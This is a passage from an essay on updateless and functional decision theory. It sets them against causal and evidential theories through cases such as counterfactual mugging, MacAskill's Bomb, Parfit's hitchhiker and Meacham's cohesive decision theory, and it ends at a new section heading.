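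*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) bases another version of the theory on regret. Hammond borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling. He then realizes that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Buying it would be a mistake he could have foreseen, which Hammond distinguishes from bad luck in a lottery that was worth entering. Supporters of UDT think someone who has paid Omega simply lost a good bet, while critics think that person made a foreseeable mistake by giving away $100 they could have kept.

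Hammond's theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because his trees can't include a predictor. Each chance node has fixed probabilities and each path has a fixed consequence, so nothing in one branch can depend on what the agent would do in another. In such trees, a UDT agent satisfies all three conditions, for the same reason that the umbrella planner and the walker chose the same acts. In counterfactual mugging, however, the consequence of tails depends on what the agent would do after heads. A UDT agent pays when the request follows a coin toss, but would refuse if its prior began with the request and included no tails branch. It therefore violates consistency once we extend the condition to predictors. Hammond justifies the condition on the grounds that only the remaining part of the tree matters, which is false in these cases according to UDT.

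Counting more things as consequences would not reconcile the two, because it changes the agent's values. In *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025), Andrés Perea describes someone about to walk out of an argument with a friend, Barbara. He would slam the door if he thought she would have shouted at him had he stayed, and otherwise he would leave quietly. If he cares about what Barbara would have done, that can be part of the consequences, and he still counts as a consequentialist. An agent might similarly care about what it would have won on tails, but UDT recommends paying Omega even to an agent that cares only about its actual bank balance.

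### Earlier and later selves

Hammond's consistency condition separates a decision from the plans that came before it. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and separates a person at one moment, or *time-slice*, from the same person at other moments. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Hedden argues that, for judging rationality, the relationship between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from that between time-slices of two people. According to Lenman's review, *Reasons without Humans*, the view consists of two claims. The first, *Synchronicity*, is that all requirements of rationality concern a single time. The second, *Impartiality*, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

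Hedden's view even conflicts with conditioning, understood as a rule that ties present beliefs to earlier ones. Yesterday's beliefs have no special authority today, so neither does a policy that looked best by those beliefs. Abelard Podgorski objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* (2016) that some norms govern processes, which take time, and that Hedden's arguments don't count against these norms. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016) that there may be requirements on processes such as reasoning, as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single moments. Neither position gives UDT much support, because a norm about how to reason from one minute to the next doesn't oblige anyone to pay Omega.

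Anthony DiGiovanni applies time-slice rationality to UDT, using the transparent boxes. The earlier self has not yet seen the boxes, and the later self is looking at a full one. They share values but have different evidence, and DiGiovanni argues that neither has a privileged view that both must adopt. The earlier self matters to the later one only as another agent it might need to coordinate with. If they end up with less money than they could have had, that results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom fully controls the outcome.

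Schwarz reaches a similar view by asking what an agent can control. His *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, in which an agent first faces a version of Newcomb's problem and then bets on whether the predictor was right. CDT allows two pairs of acts, and each pays $50 less than some other pair whatever the prediction was. Schwarz accepts this result. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma also do worse than they could have, but neither could have brought about the better outcome alone. Similarly, an agent making its first choice doesn't directly control its second.

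A defender of UDT might say that the earlier self can decide to leave the $1,000. DiGiovanni answers that if the earlier self can bind the later one, it should, and UDT isn't needed to explain why. But an intention doesn't bind the later self, just as one person's support for a social norm doesn't oblige others to follow it. Everyday intentions seem to work because people usually learn nothing important before acting on them, or because people have changed what they will want when the time comes. Someone who has worked up the willpower to go to the gym may find it easier to go than to stay home, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about telling it. DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when the money is in plain view.

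The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the opposite side on Parfit's hitchhiker. Someone stranded in the desert would gladly rig a bomb to blow off their own arm in the city if they failed to pay, and Carlsmith wonders why they shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking why your mother doesn't burn $5 when she finds you safe in the city and the harmless driver demands it. She values your survival as much as you do, but burning the money would do nothing for it. The comparison is a little unfair because the driver never predicted what your mother would do. If the driver had rescued you only because of a prediction that she would burn the $5, a UDT agent in her place would burn it, and the two sides would disagree about her as they do about the hitchhiker.

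### "Even from my perspective"

Defenders of UDT sometimes say that the later self is choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is part of the policy that makes the most money "even from my perspective". DiGiovanni replies that this policy makes the most money only according to the prior, which reflects uncertainty about what the boxes contain. The later self has no such uncertainty, so the argument assumes that the later self should be updateless.

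This charge succeeds, since the policy comes out $1,000 behind once the agent has conditioned on seeing the million. A defender who appeals to the prior needs some other reason for doing so, such as the fact that an updateless agent never wants to bind itself or avoid information. DiGiovanni sees no independent reason to define "winning" from any perspective other than the agent's own, but this criticism also assumes that the agent's own perspective is the one it has after seeing the boxes. A UDT agent knows what is in the boxes too, but it denies that this knowledge should determine how it evaluates its options.

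DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self may have good reason to become convinced of updatelessness if this would make the later self leave the $1,000. Time-slice rationality is a standard for what counts as winning, and an agent can sometimes win by that standard without believing in it. But this practical reason to believe in UDT does not hold in every case where people apply the theory.

- *Self-locating beliefs.* Some people use updatelessness to defend a view about how likely one is to be one observer rather than another. They do so even where no earlier self existed that could have wanted a commitment.
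- *Logical updatelessness.* Some versions of the theory ask an agent to set aside even logical facts it knows. DiGiovanni objects that nobody "floated around in a void" before learning whether they would exist.
- *False commitments.* People who mistake an intention for a commitment may give up money without having gained anything, because they could always have chosen otherwise.

The first two cases weaken the argument that one should act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act, because nobody was there to want the commitment. They do not show that UDT is inconsistent, since the theory requires a prior but does not require that anyone ever held it.

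*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) gives an extreme example of this worry. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would still rather be miserable than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

Suppose a happy life is worth 10 units of utility, a miserable one 8 and nonexistence 0. Let p be the probability that the father's choice depended on the same algorithm. For an updateless agent, having children is worth 8 and not having them is worth 10(1 − p), so having them is better if p is above 0.2. But the man already knows he exists, and an agent that used this knowledge would choose the happy life.

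Readers objected that if the father faced the same choice, the grandfather must have too, and so on back to an ancestor whose existence was never in question. Schwarz answered that the man only has to believe that the choices were probably the same, which saves the example from contradiction. Another reader pointed out that a son who follows CDT faces an easier problem, because his father's choice to have him doesn't depend on his own. That is a fair objection to using the case to compare theories, but it doesn't explain why a man who knows he exists should make himself miserable.

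### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice, and put a bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted the agent would take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. The agent is the only person left in the universe and will never face another predictor, so its choice can't affect its reputation.

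According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box. Suppose burning to death is as bad for the agent as losing D dollars. Before the forecast, the two options compare as follows:

- A policy of taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, so its expected loss is D / 10²⁴.
- A policy of taking the right box always costs $100.

The left box is better if D / 10²⁴ is less than $100, or equivalently if D is less than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If the agent values its life at $10 million, the policy of taking the left box has an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁷.

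The calculation is very different for an agent that has looked in the box. If q is its probability that the bomb is there, taking the left box has an expected loss of qD. With D at $10 million, this is less than $100 only if q is below 1 in 100,000. An agent that can see the bomb and read the note should have a much higher q. MacAskill's argument therefore doesn't require certainty, and he notes that one could replace Guaranteed Payoffs with a similar principle for agents who are almost certain.

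MacAskill considers the recommendation to take the left box much less plausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. He treats Guaranteed Payoffs as a basic constraint on any decision theory, so he thinks a single clear violation is enough to reject FDT, and the same reasoning would also be grounds for rejecting UDT.

### Does it matter that the case is so rare?

Demski replied below MacAskill's post that an agent inclined to take the left box would almost never see a bomb there. He said that objecting to the agent's policy because of this one case is like complaining about a bet with excellent odds after losing it. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared the objection to calling airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed.

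These comparisons show that the policy is good to have, judged in advance, but not that the agent should carry it out after seeing the bomb. The passengers can no longer get off the plane, but the agent can still save its life for $100.

Vaniver's other example is closer. A predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but can refuse to pay if it loses. The predictor pays the $2 only if it expects that the agent would have paid the $1. An agent that would pay gains 50 cents on average, while one that would refuse gains nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that has lost should refuse, so it can never profit from such a bet. This is a drawback of the principle only for people who think that winnings from the other side of the coin should count. The example is a small version of counterfactual mugging, and anyone who refuses to pay Omega will also refuse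 here.

Demski also objected that Guaranteed Payoffs presupposes a particular meaning of maximizing utility. A supporter of UDT can say that taking the right box fails to maximize utility, because that policy has lower expected utility under the prior. The principle does build in an updateful standard, but MacAskill offers it as more obvious than any complete decision theory, and one can appeal to an obvious judgment without first proving it. Two readers made the better objection that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay after reaching the city. People who accept the principle because of Bomb have to accept this too, unless the hitchhiker cares about honesty or gratitude as well as money.

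### What the simulation saw

Demski also replied that a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, a requirement that *Coherent Care* later developed. Dai pointed out that MacAskill's description omits an important detail, namely whether the agent saw a bomb in the predictor's simulation. The table gives the approximate expected loss of each policy in both versions.

| On seeing a bomb | On seeing no bomb | Simulation sees no bomb | Simulation sees a bomb |
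|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | D / 10²⁴ | D / 10²⁴ |
| right | left | $100 / 10²⁴ | $100 |
| right | right | $100 | $100 |
| left | right | D | $100 + D / 10²⁴ |

If the simulation saw no bomb, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one holds a bomb. A real bomb then means that the predictor made one of her extremely rare mistakes, and UDT recommends paying the $100 for the right box, as MacAskill would. In this case the reply succeeds completely, because UDT doesn't give the answer he finds absurd.

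MacAskill could specify that the simulation saw a bomb, which would bring back the conflict. But then an agent that sees a bomb can't tell whether it is itself real or simulated. Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply, because the agent isn't certain what situation it is in.

Dai nevertheless thought that a version of the argument works against UDT as a theory for humans. A selfish person might reason that if they are a simulation, they will vanish after choosing and their choice won't matter to them, whereas if they are real, the left box will kill them. They should therefore take the right box. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me", so the agent has to care about its copies. Dai didn't consider this a problem for designing an AI, because an AI need not be selfish in this way.

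Another reader noted that the predictor might not need a simulation. If she studied the agent's reasoning without creating anything that could have its experiences, the agent can be sure it is real. UDT still recommends the left box if the forecast depends on how the agent would respond to a bomb. None of the replies removes the conflict in this version, so a supporter of UDT has to accept that the agent should knowingly burn to death to carry out a policy that would almost certainly have saved it $100.

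### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

One reader suggested that the horror of burning and the tiny chance of error may distort people's judgment about Bomb. Schwarz gives a case with neither a bomb nor a simulation. Someone has a secret that would ruin them if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face a similar threat again. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because for this victim, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

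A reader named James replied that FDT recommends paying if the demand is small enough compared with the blackmailer's error rate. Suppose the demand is $1, ruin costs $100,000, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. If the blackmailer also threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse, someone who would pay loses $1 and someone who would refuse loses $100,000e on average. Refusing is better only if e is less than 1 in 100,000. With an error rate of 1%, refusing loses $1,000 on average, so UDT recommends paying.

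Schwarz agreed that this depends on the blackmailer's accuracy, but pointed out that FDT still recommends refusing if the blackmailer is accurate enough. With an error rate of one in a million, a policy of refusing loses 10 cents on average, but someone who refuses after receiving the threat loses $100,000 to save $1. James's reply makes the objectionable case much rarer but doesn't eliminate it.

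The LessWrong user dxu replied differently, arguing that a victim who refuses is probably a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. As in Bomb, dxu's argument works only if the forecast contains something able to wonder whether it is real. If the blackmailer is merely a good judge of character, the victim has no reason to doubt that he is real.

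One of Schwarz's readers suggested an example without threats, which Schwarz helped to work out. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that, before paying him, she had worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9 if she asked for it, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Returning the money is the better policy, since it leaves Fred with $11 instead of $10. But Fred already has the $20, Alice can't take any of it, and critics see no reason why he should give her $9.

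### Which processes run the same algorithm

Some of MacAskill's other objections concern the link between the agent and the predictor. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign whenever the first doesn't, and omits it whenever the first does. The foreign calculator could be computing the negative of each answer, or it could be running the same algorithm in a notation where the minus sign has the opposite meaning. MacAskill argues that no deeper fact settles which description is right. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then depend on an arbitrary interpretation, and so would the agent's decision.

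One reader answered that a simulation that prints its choices in French is still a simulation of the agent, since each of its outputs corresponds to one of the agent's. This deals with differences in notation, but not with MacAskill's further worry that someone interpreting loosely enough could find the agent's algorithm almost anywhere, even in part of the US economy. Demski acknowledged that a satisfactory account of computation would have to exclude such matches, and that the lack of one is a big challenge for FDT. The objection doesn't affect what UDT recommends in Bomb, because the problem already specifies how outcomes depend on the agent's policy.

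MacAskill also objects that FDT draws a sharp line where none exists. Suppose a physical process influences both the agent's choice and the contents of Newcomb's box, and we gradually make it more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one. Demski and others replied that every theory that picks the best option has such switches. For example, a traveler who cares only about price will switch hotels if the one they prefer becomes slightly more expensive than another. This answers the complaint about sudden changes, but UDT's supporters still have to explain how much the contents of the box depend on the agent's algorithm at each step.

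### What counts as doing better

MacAskill finds the claim that FDT agents get more utility too vague to assess. It could mean more utility over a lifetime, over repeated trials of one problem, or in possible worlds other than the agent's own. He also argues that the best theory to follow depends on what the world is like. For example, he would want his child to follow any other theory if the world burned followers of FDT at the stake.

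Schwarz makes this point with a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes, so people who would take only one do worse. This demon is harder to dismiss as unfair than one that punishes people for the name of their theory, because it responds only to what the agent would choose.

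UDT's answer depends on the prior. Taking one box in Newcomb's problem gains an agent $999,000 there if the predictor is perfect, but costs $1,000,000 in the Revenge case. UDT therefore recommends taking one box only if the prior gives the Revenge case at least slightly less weight than the original problem. Schwarz doubts that anyone can say which of the two problems an agent is more likely to face.

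Demski made the claim about utility precise by saying that UDT achieves the highest expected utility according to its own prior. MacAskill objected with the example of someone whose prior favored avocado sandwiches over hummus, but who has since tasted both and found that they prefer hummus. They should obviously choose hummus, but he thought the prior would recommend avocado. Demski correctly replied that the best policy according to the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like. If the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0, and the prior chance of preferring avocado is 0.6, always choosing avocado has an expected utility of 0.6, while choosing by taste has an expected utility of 1.

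The sandwich example fails because what happens in the avocado case doesn't depend on what the person would do if they preferred hummus. Its failure doesn't show that expected utility calculated from the prior is the right measure when predictors are involved. In the comments on his post, Schwarz proposes comparing theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. Selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on this test, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right one. In the version of Bomb where the simulation saw a bomb, Schwarz's test starts with the bomb already in the box, and taking the right box saves the agent's life for $100. Demski's test starts before the prediction, and a policy of taking the left box saves almost exactly $100.

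## Whether the two theories answer different questions

Perhaps Schwarz's test and Demski's test are both sound and answer different questions. Model-based consequentialism would then identify the best act given what the agent now knows, while UDT would identify the best policy or disposition to have. Counterfactual mugging seems to fit this description, since a disposition to pay Omega is worth having before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money.

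But an agent facing Omega still has to pay or refuse. Philosophers argued about such conflicts between plans and acts long before Dai's post, and those whose views came closest to UDT were trying to say what an agent should do at the time of choosing.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends resolute choice against two alternatives, naive (or "myopic") choice and sophisticated choice. McClennen finds the distinction between these two in an article by the economist Robert Strotz.

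- A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will carry it out. At the next decision, it chooses afresh.
- A *sophisticated* chooser first predicts its own later choices, then picks the best plan among those it expects to carry out.
- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, even where a fresh choice would go the other way.

Strotz was mostly concerned with people who overvalue what they can consume soon. In counterfactual mugging, the agent's tastes stay the same and only its information changes, but the three kinds of chooser still behave differently. Suppose the agent hears about the offer before the toss, and Omega predicts perfectly.

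| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Act after heads | Average gain it expects | Average gain it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | pay | refuse | $4,950 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | refuse | refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Resolute | pay | pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |

The naive chooser plans to pay Omega but refuses after heads. Omega foresees this, so the naive chooser wins nothing on tails. The sophisticated chooser knows it would refuse, so it never plans to pay. It is therefore dynamically consistent in the academic sense. It is not consistent in the stronger sense, because it would give up to $4,950 for a device that forced it to pay Omega. The naive chooser would see no use for the device, since it wrongly expects to pay anyway.

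A UDT agent acts like the resolute chooser here, but it doesn't need an earlier plan to do so.

### Gauthier on commitments worth keeping

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would do better by harvesting together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, doesn't care about his neighbor and is a poor liar. Once his harvest is in, returning the help would take effort and bring him no benefit. The neighbor realizes this and doesn't help him, so each harvests alone.

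Gauthier concludes that the first farmer is deliberating badly. He holds that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it. A farmer who sincerely offers to return the help, and then returns it, is therefore acting rationally.

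Gauthier applies the same reasoning to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A rich scholar will give you a million dollars at midnight if, at that moment, you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and by eight you will already know whether you got the money. Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin. UDT also implies that you should, provided that the scholar's judgment of your intention depends on what you would do in the morning.

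However, Gauthier thinks a commitment is worth keeping only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had never made the commitment. The farmer and the toxin drinker pass this test. An agent that commits to paying Omega and then sees heads fails it, because without the commitment it would keep its $100.

In another version of the farming story, this limit leads him to a different answer from UDT. Harvesting alone is worth 5 to the first farmer. Exchanging help has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth 0, and the farmer learns which before it is time to return the help. An unconditional promise is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on average, more than harvesting alone. But in the unlucky case, keeping the promise leaves the farmer worse off than never having made it. Under his limit, the farmer can therefore sincerely promise only to return the help if things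 turn out well. That offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the neighbor, who declines because harvesting alone is worth 9. UDT recommends returning the help in both cases, which gives the first farmer 6.4 on average.

Gauthier once held a view that gives the same answer as UDT here. On that view, an agent deciding whether to keep a promise would ask only whether making the promise was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time. He gave this view up because an agent that carries out a failed threat is ignoring its new knowledge that the threat was a mistake.

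Gauthier partly makes up for this by letting agents commit to general policies. A firm may punish one price cutter at a loss if its policy of retaliation still leaves it better off than having no such policy. Similarly, an agent that has already won $10,000 from Omega could pay after each of its next 100 losing tosses and be no worse off than if it had never adopted the policy. An agent that loses the first toss and expects no more offers should refuse to pay. Gauthier also rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more if they failed than the whole policy could ever gain. By the same reasoning, his agent would not burn to death in Bomb. UDT has no such limit, because it weighs a disaster only by its probability under the prior.

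### Parfit's reply

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit argues that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. He imagines being on a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. Neither can hide their intentions, so Parfit makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would not be rational to refuse to hand over the coconut.

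Gauthier's later view at first allows Parfit to give in to the threat, since his disposition to ignore threats has turned out badly. But suppose ignoring threats had once saved Parfit's life. He would still be better off overall for having acquired the disposition, so the view would tell him to let the bomb go off. Parfit sees no reason to die because of a past benefit. UDT doesn't count past benefits in this way, but it gives the same answer if ignoring every threat was the best policy judged by the prior.

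In another of Parfit's cases, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, having seen him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man beats his children and burns his manuscripts, which does no good because the robber is already convinced. According to Parfit, Gauthier has to call these acts rational because they result from a useful disposition. UDT avoids this conclusion because it judges a policy by the acts the agent chooses and by how others respond to those choices, and the robber is responding only to the drug. If the man could still choose, the best policy would be to take the drug and leave the children and the manuscripts alone.

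The view that there is no real conflict relies on Parfit's distinction between dispositions and acts, but Parfit thinks a disagreement remains. He and Gauthier agree on which dispositions to acquire but disagree on whether it is rational to act on them.

### McClennen and the later self

McClennen treats sticking to a plan as a way for an agent to coordinate with its later selves. Adrian Piper's *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains that the plan must be defensible both when the agent makes it and when it has to be carried out. Coordination saves resources that the agent values at both times, so the later self has a reason of its own to cooperate.

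This argument works for the transparent boxes. A resolute chooser that leaves the $1,000 usually gets $1,000,000, while a sophisticated chooser usually gets $1,000. Even the later self, looking at the full box, is better off than it would have been as a sophisticated chooser. But after the coin lands heads in counterfactual mugging, a resolute chooser is $100 poorer than a sophisticated one, so McClennen's argument gives the later self no reason to pay. UDT can still recommend paying because it doesn't require the later self to gain.

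McClennen comes closer to UDT on another point. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* reports a note in which he allows that an agent without a plan may consider what it would have resolved to do if it had thought about the matter earlier. An agent that first hears of Omega's offer after the toss could then ask what it would have resolved to do, but it would still need a reason to act on the answer.

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, challenges arguments of this kind. Suppose someone plans to watch one episode of a show but, after watching it, would rather watch another. Defenders of resolutions say that people do better by their own preferences if they stick to the plan. Thoma argues that this defence fails if preferences are the standard of rationality. If more basic desires are the standard, the defence is usually unnecessary, because the temporary preference may misrepresent what the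 person wants. An appeal to basic desires can't justify paying Omega, since the agent wants money throughout and has no temporary preference that misrepresents this desire.

McClennen regarded resolute choice as an answer to the same question as the standard theory. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he contrasts treating rules as real constraints on choice with the standard "consequentialist" theory, in which a rule can only be a maxim. He thought the standard theory makes people settle for second-best outcomes.

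### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

The closest relative of UDT in academic philosophy appears in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). The paper responds to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who described an infinite decision problem that involves no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and offers Eve the pieces one by one. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units of utility. No single piece can make the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better to accept each time. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9.

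Arntzenius and his coauthors blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not her decision theory. If she could irrevocably commit to stopping after a finite number of pieces, standard theory would let her do so. Meacham objects that this only shows Eve would do well in some other situation. In her actual situation, her theory still leads her to disaster, and other theories don't.

One such theory is what Meacham calls *cohesive decision theory*, which tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they could. A strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current beliefs, its utilities and the acts available. The value of a strategy is

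CoEU(s) = Σ P₀(w : s) × U₀(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w. P₀(w : s) is the agent's initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows s, and U₀ gives its initial utilities. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act that the strategy assigns to its present situation.

This is nearly the rule for UDT 1.1. Meacham points out that, unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, it requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment. The agent also uses what it has learned, because the strategy can assign different acts to different beliefs. Meacham prefers the initial probabilities to be those an agent ought to have without any evidence, rather than those it happened to be born with.

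Some differences from UDT remain:

- **How to suppose a strategy.** Meacham allows both an evidential and a causal version. If Newcomb's predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, even a causal agent that could bind itself would take both boxes, unlike a UDT agent.
- **Logical facts.** The agent supposes that it follows a strategy, not that a particular algorithm has certain outputs. The theory therefore doesn't say how to treat copies of the algorithm, though in the evidential version an agent's strategy can be evidence about what its copies do.
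- **Changing values.** The formula uses the agent's initial utilities. Someone who once cared only about happiness and now cares only about money would have to keep promoting happiness. Meacham also gives a version with current utilities. UDT assumes a fixed utility function, so the question doesn't arise.

Meacham acknowledges that cohesive decision theory has an awkward result. A recovering alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she would probably start drinking if she went. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home.

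Critics asked Meacham why anyone should act on initial beliefs instead of current ones. Meacham replied that they were assuming that acting reasonably means maximizing expected utility according to current beliefs, which is the point in dispute. Cohesive decision theory, like CDT and EDT, is a rule for choosing acts, and it competes with them directly.

### A commitment instead of a theory of rationality

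"Commitment theory", a recent proposal, is an attempt to keep UDT's recommendations without claiming that they are rational. Everyone agrees that committing oneself before a prediction can be beneficial. A person could therefore make one standing commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. In Bomb, such a person would take the left box out of loyalty to their past self while admitting that the act makes no sense on its own. Commitment theory would then study which irrational choices to bind oneself to, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational.

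Committing to pay is obviously good, as supporters say, only if the prediction comes later, because the commitment can then influence it. Suppose Omega tossed the coin and made its prediction last year. Under CDT, committing today to pay has a 50% chance of costing $100 and cannot win anything. If the agent already knows that the coin landed heads, the commitment has no benefit under EDT either. It is good to commit to paying in future cases, but it doesn't follow that one should now honor every commitment that would have been good in the past. UDT covers past cases too, so it needs a defense that the commitment reading doesn't supply. Supporters reply that this gap is small in practice, because almost nobody has been the subject of a sufficiently detailed prediction before making the commitment. DiGiovanni's objection that an intention doesn't bind one's later self also applies.

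MacAskill separates the questions in a similar way, but without any standing commitment. He proposes judging acts, dispositions and rules separately, each by what it would cause. The best disposition to have before the prediction can then be to leave the $1,000, even if the best act afterwards is to take both boxes. He thinks supporters of FDT are mostly looking for the best decision procedure, whereas CDT and EDT are *criteria of rightness*, which state what makes an act rational. If so, it would be odd to present FDT as their rival.

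His proposal agrees with UDT about which disposition is best only if the evaluation happens early enough. If an agent first hears from Omega after the coin lands heads, even the disposition to pay can only cause it to lose $100.

### What is rational, what to build and what agents will become

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The first is what makes a choice rational. The second is what kind of agent one should build, if one could choose how it makes decisions. The third is how highly capable agents will in fact decide, especially if they can rewrite themselves.

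A supporter of CDT can endorse building an agent that doesn't follow CDT, because if predictors will later study the agent, building it to take one box causes it to become richer. People who disagree about what is rational can therefore agree on most of the design. They still disagree about cases where the prediction was made before the agent existed. A designer who follows UDT sees a point in making the agent take one box in those cases, but a designer who follows CDT does not.

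The best design for an agent also doesn't settle what is rational. Parfit imagines a demon that rewards people for believing that acts are rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. People would benefit from holding this belief, or from building an agent that holds it, but the belief would still be false. UDT's supporters can answer that the predictors in their examples reward choices, not beliefs about rationality. This weakens the comparison, but they still have to explain why a beneficial disposition makes each act that results from it rational.

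Which theory agents will come to use is a separate question from which theory is the correct account of rationality. A CDT agent that could rewrite itself would keep using CDT only for predictions already made. But competition could favor CDT. In a mixed population where nobody can recognize the CDT agents, they end up richer than the UDT agents, so CDT would spread there if richer agents gradually replaced poorer ones.

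### Demski's argument from shared purpose

Demski rejects the idea that UDT and its rivals simply answer different questions. Besides the argument from calibration, Demski offers one based on what an agent is. The parts of an animal generally work toward common ends. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Demski thinks an agent is likewise a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, and that good advice should serve that purpose rather than make the decisions work against one another. Even if CDT gives the best advice for each decision, it advises the agent badly if those decisions defeat each other.

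Demski suggests, without fully endorsing, one way to make this precise. A theory's advice creates a conflict if some other way of deciding would be better from the point of view of at least one of the agent's decisions and worse from none. Eve's choices create such a conflict, because at every offer she would rather be someone who takes only the first 100 pieces than someone who takes them all. Saying that her theory answers a question about single acts does not defend it, since each of those acts belongs to a series she would prefer to replace.

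The test does not settle whether to pay in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss the agent prefers a policy of paying, but after heads it prefers a policy of refusing, so neither policy is at least as good as the other from both points of view. The same is true of the transparent boxes, since an agent that is certain the box is full would rather take the extra $1,000.

Demski recognizes this and tentatively suggests that an agent's decisions might share a purpose even if they rest on partly different beliefs about what matters. If an agent cares only about what happens in the real world, the coin helps determine which outcomes it should care about, and the agent can refuse to pay Omega without working against itself. If the agent is instead certain of its values however the coin lands, its decisions all serve the same expected utility, and it should pay. On this view, an agent that fully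 updates treats every fact as relevant to what it values, while a fully updateless agent treats no fact that way.

Demski's argument therefore defeats the reconciliation in cases like Eve's, but not in the cases that most divide UDT from its rivals. In those cases the argument depends on whether the agent that has seen heads still shares a purpose with the agent that would have seen tails, which defenders of time-slice rationality deny. "Rational" has two uses, one for judging a policy in advance and one for choosing an act. Bermúdez (2010) finds the same split in resolute choice, which looks compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. Separating the two uses settles most disputes about which dispositions to want and which agents to build, but not whether to hand over the $100, because UDT and model-based consequentialism give incompatible answers to that question.

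## Whether an agent that updates can reach the same choices

In counterfactual mugging, UDT recommends paying Omega $100 after the coin lands heads, while an agent that updates on seeing heads refuses. But that agent may have inferred too much from seeing heads. If Omega predicts the agent's choice by simulating it, and the simulated agent also sees heads, then the agent can't tell from seeing heads whether it is real or simulated. An agent that takes this uncertainty into account can update on everything it knows and still pay.

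The argument relies on *self-locating beliefs*, which are beliefs about which of several possible observers or copies one is, or which moment one is in. Whether updating leads to the policy that is best as judged before any observation depends on how the agent forms these beliefs, and philosophers disagree about how it should form them.

### The copy inside the predictor

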